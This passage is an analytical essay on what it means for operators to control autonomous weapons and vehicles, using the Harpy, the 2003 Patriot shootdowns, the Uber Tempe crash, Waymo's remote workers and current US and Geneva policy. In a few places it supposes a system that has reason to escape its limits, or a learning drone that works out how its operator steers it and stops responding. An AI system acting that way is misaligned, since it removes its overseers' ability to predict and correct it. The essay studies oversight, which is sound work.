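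A pilot whose drone had such a fault might believe that it responded to radars, and she would be right nearly every time. An enemy who discovered the exceptions could use them to steer the drone. A decoy that only made an attack more likely would give the enemy influence but not control. If the drone dived on the decoy every time, and the enemy could put the decoy anywhere, the enemy would control where the drone attacked instead of the pilot.

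### Limiting the choices in advance

Designers can make some of these problems go away by removing the choices that anyone would object to. Suppose they program the drone with the positions of three radars, all in empty desert, and make it unable to attack anything else. The drone still selects its target, but now it doesn't matter which one it selects. If M is the set of states it can select and K is the set of acceptable ones, the designers have ensured that

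M ⊆ K

In the same way, someone who puts a goat in a field without any crops doesn't need to decide what it eats.

The designers can now guarantee that the drone attacks one of the three radars if it attacks anything, but they have given the operator no control over which one. If she later needs target 2 destroyed before the others, the guarantee does not help her.

Whether a state is acceptable can also change after the designers have finished, for example if a family camps beside target 2. Choices that are acceptable separately may also be unacceptable together. A drone might be allowed to destroy either of two bridges, but destroying both would cut off a town from its hospital. Designers can prevent this by limiting sequences of choices as well as single ones, but the number of sequences soon becomes too large to check one by one.

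A limit also works only if the machine can detect when the limit applies. Engineers can easily keep a drone inside a set of coordinates, but they can't keep it from attacking civilians unless it can identify them. Wheeler thinks machines need to sort the world reliably into the categories that matter ethically to us before we can be comfortable handing them control, and he worries that learned networks will sometimes sort it differently.

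Limits on a machine's states can remove one that turns out to be necessary, as in the fatal Uber crash in Arizona that Wheeler describes. The software detected the pedestrian, who was pushing a bicycle, about six seconds before the car hit her. It classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. About one second before the impact, it determined that emergency braking was necessary. But engineers had removed the car's ability to brake in an emergency by itself, because they feared that false alarms would make it behave erratically.

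Some systems may also work against their limits. tsvibt uses *domination* to mean keeping another system within bounds so that it stays weaker and more predictable. A system that settles for a good enough result is easier to dominate than one that always tries for more, because the second has a reason to escape.

### When the system learns

So far, the operator could assume that the system would respond tomorrow as it does today. A learning system may come to respond differently, and Winning describes several ways controllers can change. Switching a computer keyboard to another layout makes the same keys produce different letters. Turning the pitch wheel on a synthesizer changes the sounds its keys can produce. Setting a digital camera to a higher resolution lets it pick up differences it previously missed.

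A learning drone could change in all these ways. It might begin to attack from a greater distance when it detects a familiar signal, acquire a manoeuvre that nobody had seen, or start to distinguish between two kinds of truck. The operator's knowledge of its responses and the designers' list of its possible choices would then be out of date, and the operator's control over its normal range would apply to the range it had before it changed.

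The numerical example shows that a good record can mislead in such a case. Suppose c starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.1 each round as the system improves. For the first six rounds, the operator can undo every move. In the seventh, c is 1.1, and from then on the worst choices take x to 1.1, 1.3, 1.6 and 2.0. She would have had no warning if she had looked only at how well she was doing.

The three aspects of autonomy that Wheeler takes from Boden each make a system harder to control in a different way. One is how much a system's own experience has shaped the mechanisms behind its behaviour. Two drones with identical software may behave differently after a year in different valleys, so we can infer less and less about one from tests on the other. Experience can also remove an ability. Wheeler reports that networks of the 2010s could learn any of 49 Atari video games, but when they learned several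 in sequence, they eventually lost the ability to play the earlier ones. A drone that passed a test in the spring might likewise fail it after a summer of learning something else.

Another of Boden's aspects is how far those mechanisms arise within the thing itself, without a designer specifying them. Wheeler's example is a computer simulation by Craig Reynolds in which each bird followed three rules: stay near the surrounding birds, avoid getting too close to them, and fly at about their speed. The birds formed flocks that stayed together as they passed obstacles, although none of the rules was about flocks.

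It can be hard to find anywhere to apply control to such a system. Ismael (2010), in *Self-Organization and Self-Governance*, compares a ship that steers by a map with a colony of termites. The ship's crew combine their readings on the map, and the orders to the sails and rudder depend on what it shows, so someone who changes the destination on the map can turn the whole ship. Termites build elaborate structures without a shared plan, each responding to its immediate surroundings, so there is no destination to change.

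One would have to act on the cues that individual termites respond to. Ismael also describes slime moulds, whose separate cells release a chemical when food is scarce and then gather where its concentration is highest. Someone who added the chemical elsewhere could presumably gather the cells there. An operator might be able to steer a swarm of drones by similar means, but she would have to find out how the whole swarm reacted, because she couldn't work that out from the rules for one drone.

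Boden's remaining aspect is how far a thing can reflect on its own mechanisms and change them. The clearest examples come from conscious human thought. A drone with this ability might work out that its operator always steers it by choosing the direction it approaches from, and stop attacking the first radar it detects. Predictions about such a system are least likely to hold when it has learned that someone is relying on them.

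Learning can also increase control. A dog that has learned 20 commands is easier to direct than one that has learned none. An operator doesn't have to predict how a system will change if she can see what it does and correct it in time, provided she keeps enough margin for error. Operators of learning systems therefore have more reason than others to keep a link that lets them observe and correct the system.

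Wheeler tentatively suggests another remedy. A machine that understood how its actions affected sentient beings, and could revise its plans accordingly, might do less harm than one that merely followed its training. He adds that its plans would have to come from real understanding of people and empathy for them. This might make the machine safe, but it wouldn't put anyone in control of it. Its users would rely on its aims matching theirs, like the operator whose strong system also aimed for x at 0.

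### Controlling another person

People score higher on Boden's three aspects than any dog or drone, yet people control one another all the time. Suppose somebody wants a guard to leave his gate. An officer could order him to another post, a gunman could threaten to shoot him, or a liar could tell him that his daughter is waiting at the station. In each case the guard himself chooses to walk away, for a reason he accepts.

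A general can control privates at a distance by giving orders to a commander, who gives orders to them. tsvibt contrasts this with a request to a free person, who can refuse and who isn't subject to any superior power held by the person asking. But a soldier can also refuse an order if he accepts the punishment. Dennett's definition depends more on whether he would refuse than on whether he can. If a guard would go to whichever post an officer named, the officer controls which post he is at. A friend whose requests the guard would always grant would have the same control, though a good friend would seldom use it. This sounds odd because we don't think of the friend as being in command.

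Under the gunman's threat, the guard can stay at the gate or stay alive, but not both. He still chooses between them. The gunman can predict the choice only if he knows which the guard cares about more, and a guard who would rather die than leave isn't under the gunman's control.

Rewards have a similar weakness. In *Social Control*, Rick Marken says that his employer controls what he does and he controls how much money he gets. He says this works while both will settle for a little less than they want. He would expect conflict if his employer were the only company in town and insisted on a way of working he disliked. William Powers also points out there that you can't reward people with something they know how to get without your permission.

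Bourbon and colleagues also discuss Twin Oaks, a community founded in Virginia in 1967 on the principles of *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's novel about a society run by rewarding good behaviour. Within two or three years, its members had dropped many of those principles because they conflicted with what the members wanted. This is one community, described by people who already thought Skinner was wrong, but it illustrates how people can change their responses to a method of control once they see how it works.

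Powers goes further and says that only "overwhelming physical force" can control a control system. The simulated sheepdog is a counterexample, and Powers says in the same discussion that living together often means letting others control our behaviour. Force also works differently from an order or a threat. If two soldiers carry the guard away from the gate, they override his choice.

The liar leaves the guard's options as they were. Nobody will shoot the guard if he stays, and nobody has ordered him to go. He still chooses where to go, but he falsely believes that walking to the station will let him see his daughter, so he loses control over whether he sees her. The liar's control is usually narrower than the officer's, because the liar needs a believable story for each place he might want the guard to go. It also lasts only until the guard discovers the lie.

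Parents control a child through orders, threats, rewards and sometimes lies, and by shaping what the child will want later. Why Evolution Is True's *Dan Dennett and Sean Carroll on illusions, consciousness, free will* (2020) quotes Dennett as saying that parents eventually have to launch their children, who are then "no longer guided missiles". He says we dare to let parents do this because we trust them to have done their best to raise responsible people who can control themselves. A two-year-old already selects most of her own movements, but her parents can still get her to bed. Their control over her ends years later, when they can no longer get her to do what they want or decide to stop trying.

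## What operators of existing weapons and vehicles can make them do

Armies have had weapons much like the hunting drone for more than thirty years. Other existing machines let their operators do more, or give them more time to act. We can compare these machines by asking what states each can enter, which of those states the operator can cause or prevent, what the operator can see, and how long the operator has to act.

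### A weapon without a radio link

Israel Aerospace Industries designed the Harpy in the 1980s to destroy air-defence radars, and advertises it as an autonomous "fire and forget" weapon. Its crew programs a search area and the kinds of radar signal to look for, then launches it. The Harpy flies to the area and circles. When its receiver picks up a signal that matches one in its library, it dives on the source and explodes. If it finds nothing before its fuel runs low, it destroys itself.

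Before launch, the crew can decide whether to fire the Harpy, where to send it, and which signals it will respond to, taking as long as the battle allows. After launch, they can't see its search or change what it does. If they know that only one radar in the area is working, they can still make the Harpy attack that radar, because they can predict before launch what it will do. If three are working, the weapon selects which one to attack.

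The crew of a radar under attack by a Harpy may have more power over the weapon than the people who launched it. Published descriptions say the Harpy can break off its dive and resume searching if the radar goes silent. If so, the crew can save the radar by switching it off, although it then can't do its job.

The same company later built the Harop, which carries a camera and a data link, so that its operator can pick a target and call off an attack. The two weapons look alike and explode in much the same way, but the link gives the Harop's operator more control.

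### One minute at a Patriot console

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. It can track an object, classify it, get its launchers ready and fire. In semi-automatic mode, the computer recommends a shot and a person has to press a key to fire. In automatic mode, it fires unless somebody stops it.

On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both men on board. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published the next year, found that the Patriot's computer had classified the descending jet as a missile that homes in on radars, partly because its criteria for such missiles were very broad. The crew sent an identification request and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's identification equipment had failed. The battery's own communications equipment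 was still in transit, so the crew lacked information that other units could have given them. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired to protect themselves.

The inquiry also concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the jet if the crew had waited, because the jet's flight path was about to change. The crew could have prevented the launch by doing nothing, so they had the power of a veto. But their screen showed the Tornado as an incoming missile, and they had no good way to find out that this was wrong.

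Ten days later, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre says that a commander believed a missile was incoming and ordered the battery to bring its launchers to "ready", but did not order it to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. In semi-automatic mode, the same order would only have prepared the battery to fire, and a person would still have had to decide whether to do so. The commander could put the launchers in the "ready" state whenever he liked, but he didn't know what would happen when he did so that day.

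The US Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. It reported that the system operated largely automatically and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. This made sense for the heavy missile attacks that the designers had in mind. In Iraq, however, the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the computer mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile only once in every 10,000 sorties, it would still produce about four false alarms alongside nine real missiles, so nearly a third of the alarms would be false. Trusting every alarm would therefore be much riskier in Iraq than in the war the designers had planned for. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training.

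### Five seconds in Tempe

The fatal Uber crash that Wheeler uses as an example happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. The test car could follow its route, change lanes, slow down and stop. The safety driver could override it by braking or turning the wheel, and she could see the road through the windscreen. The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, published in 2019, gives a more exact timeline than Wheeler does.

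| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software changes its classification several times |
| 1.2 | The software recognises that a collision is imminent and begins a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the car begins to slow down |
| 0.02 | The driver takes the wheel |

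Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it stopped using the record of her earlier positions, which made it harder for the software to detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay because they were worried about false alarms, and they intended it to give the software time to check the hazard or the driver time to take over. But the software didn't alert the driver when the delay started.

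The car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour, or nearly 20 metres a second. If hard braking slows a car by 7 metres a second every second, this car needed about 28 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 1.4 seconds at its original speed. A driver therefore had to brake at least 1.4 seconds before the impact to stop in time, but the alarm sounded 1.2 seconds after that point.

The safety driver had been streaming a television programme on her phone, and she looked back at the road about a second before the impact. The Safety Board found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and said Uber's poor supervision of its drivers and its failure to deal with their growing complacency had contributed. A few months before the crash, the company had cut the crew of each test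 car from two people to one. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

The Patriot crew had a minute, about ten times as long as this driver. She could have seen what was wrong by looking up, but the crew's screen would have shown a missile for the whole minute. So we can infer little about an operator's control from the time available unless we also know what the operator could have learned in that time.

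### How quickly people take over

Researchers have measured how long people need to take over from a self-driving car. In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator while the simulated car drives itself. An alarm sounds because of something ahead, such as a broken-down vehicle, and the researchers record how long the volunteer takes to brake or steer.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 such studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019). They compared conditions within studies, looked for patterns across studies, and fitted a statistical model that used both kinds of evidence. The average take-over time was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages for particular groups ranged from about 0.7 seconds to almost 20. All three methods showed that people took longer if they were holding a device or looking at another task. People were quicker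 when the situation was urgent, when they had already done one takeover in the experiment, and when the alarm included a sound or vibration, not just a light. Times also varied more between people in conditions with longer averages, so the average predicts an individual's time less well in those conditions.

If the Uber driver had needed the average time, plus 1.4 seconds for braking, an alarm would have had to sound about 4.1 seconds before the impact. The radar detected the pedestrian 1.5 seconds before that, so an alarm at first detection might have saved her. But the software first classified her as a vehicle, and if a car sounded an alarm for every vehicle near its path, its driver would soon learn to ignore the alarm.

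Drivers can also start steering before they can steer well. Merat and colleagues (2014) found in a simulator that drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after the automation handed over to them. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) let 26 drivers take over when they felt ready, with no emergency, and the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. If drivers need that long when they can choose, a design that allows them three seconds requires them to act before they have understood the situation.

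These results predate most of the driverless taxis now on the road. They also probably overstate how well drivers respond, because volunteers in a simulator expect something to happen within the hour, while a test driver may have gone round the same streets for months without needing to intervene.

### Advice to a driverless taxi

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, doesn't ask anyone to take over the driving, so nobody has to be ready to do it quickly. Its cars can drive, wait and pull over, and they can send questions to a remote worker, such as whether a row of cones has closed a lane. The worker sees live video from the car's cameras and a model of its surroundings, and can answer the question or suggest a path by drawing it. In a May 2024 description of this work, Waymo said that the car doesn't rely only on the worker's input and is in control of the vehicle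 at all times.

A worker can suggest a path to a self-driving car but can't make the car take it if the car's own software finds a reason against it. The worker therefore has influence in Rescher's sense, though this influence may be very strong if the car almost always takes the suggested path. The worker also doesn't have to answer before a countdown ends, because a car that is stuck behind cones waits for an answer. When the car has to brake for a child, it does so without asking anybody.

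Waiting can also cause problems, as it did during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo says that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and that they got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes request confirmation from a worker, and they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up and the waiting cars added to the congestion. If staff can answer 40 requests a minute and the cars send 60, the number of waiting cars grows by 20 every minute. Each worker could still do as much for a car as on any other day, but most of the cars had to wait for that help.

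The passenger, who can change the destination on the way, has much of the control that the remote worker lacks.

### Which operators were in control

The answers below depend on which outcome is meant, so each row names one. The Patriot row is about the crew that shot down the Tornado.

| Operator and outcome | Power to steer (Dennett) | Guaranteed result (Rescher) | Dependable success (Shepherd) | Responsiveness to reasons (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven) | Setting goals (Chin and colleagues) |
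|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy crew: which of three radars it hits | No | No | Little | Yes, if they chose the area well | Yes, if any radar will do |
| Patriot crew: whether the missile launches | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Uber safety driver: whether the car hits the pedestrian | Yes, until 1.4 seconds before | Yes, until 1.4 seconds before | Little | No | No |
| Waymo's remote worker: which path a stuck car takes | No | No | Depends how often the car agrees | Yes, if car and worker together respond well | No |

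The Patriot crew could launch or hold fire, and either choice would have taken effect. But the crew and the computer together would have fired at that symbol whether it stood for a missile or a friendly jet, so they weren't tracking the reason that mattered most. They also failed at their own goal of stopping an attack. The Harpy crew can't steer the weapon after launch, but like the soldiers with Wood's anti-tank weapon, they can still meet the tracking and tracing conditions if they choose the area well and know the weapon's limits.

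A law that requires a person to press a key before each shot permits what happened to the Tornado and forbids the Harpy, even over an empty desert. If the law instead requires only that attacks serve good reasons, it may permit a weapon that nobody can stop when an ambulance arrives. I think the Tornado is the more serious warning, because a requirement for a human decision is easy to write, and a crew with no way to check what its screen shows can easily satisfy it.

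The accounts divide differently on the Uber row. By Dennett's and Rescher's standards, the driver had control because her brakes worked and she had time to use them. Shepherd asks how often she would have succeeded in avoiding pedestrians in circumstances like the actual ones, and someone watching a phone would often fail. A defender of Dennett can say that she had control and didn't use it, which is why people blamed her. That is a good answer about the driver, but it is less useful to a company deciding whether one bored person in each car is an adequate safeguard, because the company needs to know how often that person will look up.

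On Shepherd's account, whether the worker controls the taxi can't be determined without figures for how often the car takes the worker's advice. On the goal-setting account, the worker doesn't control it, because the passenger chose the destination, the company decided how its cars should behave, and the worker only helps carry out those choices.

### What American policy asks for

The US rule on such weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive whose 2012 version supplied the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the Pentagon distinguishes semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous weapons. A Patriot in automatic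 mode is operator-supervised because its crew can step in, and the Harpy is autonomous.

The directive's requirement of "judgment" is weaker than it might seem. War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, argues that the directive doesn't prohibit any type of autonomous weapon, and that people should exercise their judgment when they authorise force, before they deploy the weapon. It adds that the phrase "in the loop" suggests continuous human oversight, which even ordinary weapons lack. The directive's exemptions support this reading, because they cover both unguided munitions, which nobody can steer after firing, and munitions that an operator guides by hand to the target. A rule that was mainly about the power to steer would be unlikely to treat those two alike.

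The judgment clause therefore comes closest to the goal-setting account, in which a commander decides what should happen and delegates the rest. Shepherd's account better fits the directive's testing requirements. The Department of Defense says a weapon must have shown appropriate performance and reliability under realistic conditions. The 2012 version called the failures that such testing should prevent "unintended engagements". It defined these, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, as uses of force that damage people or objects the operators did not intend as targets, including unacceptable harm to bystanders. Both Patriot shootings in 2003 would meet that definition.

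It is uncertain whether the 2023 text is still in force. In June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive. No new version appears to have become public by early December, but the Pentagon doesn't publish all its policies.

The memorandum gives two definitions that are more exact than anything in the directive's judgment clause. "Controllability" is the ability to monitor what a system does and take corrective action as needed, which is close to Dennett's power to steer, with feedback added. "Steerability" is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, which restates the goal-setting account. By these definitions, a Harpy is steerable before launch but not controllable after it, unless "system" includes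 the crew who decide whether to launch another one.

Under the memorandum, agencies must also make sure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system the military depends on, or change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A manufacturer's override would therefore count as a defect.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, covers targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine describes an expected move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". For the operator, this is the change from a Patriot's semi-automatic mode to its automatic mode, which leaves them with only negative control. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's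 AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. The doctrine and the official's statement could both be true, since the official was describing current practice.

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on ten Pentagon AI projects, some of them at an early stage. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the officials behind three of the projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Officials behind six had identified risks in using their systems in the field. Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, but they suggest that monitoring, one half of controllability, is far from assured.

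A Senate committee has tried to define what human judgment requires. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that the directive's phrase has lacked a clear definition. Under the committee's draft, human operators must be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene or end its operation. Fail-safes must allow manual control, and the people in charge must get adequate monitoring data. The weapon must also record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. Most of these requirements concern control in Dennett's sense, and the records would help investigators trace responsibility. A Harpy would fail most of the requirements. The draft may not pass Congress, and the House version is less specific.

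America's allies use other words. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that British policy requires "appropriate human oversight", and that the wider British framework refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". That framework borrows its vocabulary from the account based on human reasons. NATO's wording is mostly about answerability. Under its principles, which call for appropriate judgment and care, "clear human responsibility shall apply".

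### The Red Cross and the Geneva talks

Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the treaty the International Committee of the Red Cross wants would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest. In its 2021 position, the committee proposed limiting the types of target, how long the weapon operates, and the area and scale of its use, and keeping it away from places where civilians are present. Humans would also have to supervise the weapon and be able to intervene and switch it off in time.

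The ban on unpredictable weapons requires that people can foresee what a weapon will do, so it comes closest to the account of control as dependable success. The restrictions combine two other ideas of control. Limits on place and target remove unacceptable choices in advance, as when the designers confined the drone to three radars in the desert, while the off switch lets the operator veto what the weapon is doing. The Red Cross seems to want both because either can fail. Civilians could move into an approved area, or an enemy could jam the off switch.

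Governments have been discussing these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than ten years. Its Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, said in Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı* that states will write the text first and then decide whether to make it binding, non-binding or a mixture of the two.

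This was less than most governments wanted. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report, says about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross said the conference had missed an opportunity and, according to Anews, pointed out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before.

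The mandate doesn't commit anyone to an account of control, but participants argued over the wording of earlier drafts. The diplomats' phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control" combines "judgment", the American term, with "control", the term campaigners prefer. The *CCW Report*, published by Reaching Critical Will, an organisation that follows the talks, describes a discussion before the experts' March 2026 session. One delegation wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems and systems that don't allow meaningful human control. Some participants complained that previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was no longer in the text. Predictability and reliability are part of Shepherd's account, and traceability is close to tracing.

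Even a ban on unpredictable weapons would need to specify whether it applies to fine states or only to coarse ones. It would cover a Harpy launched at a valley with three radars if it applied to fine states, but not if it applied only to coarse states, because everyone knows that the Harpy will attack a radar in that valley or destroy itself.
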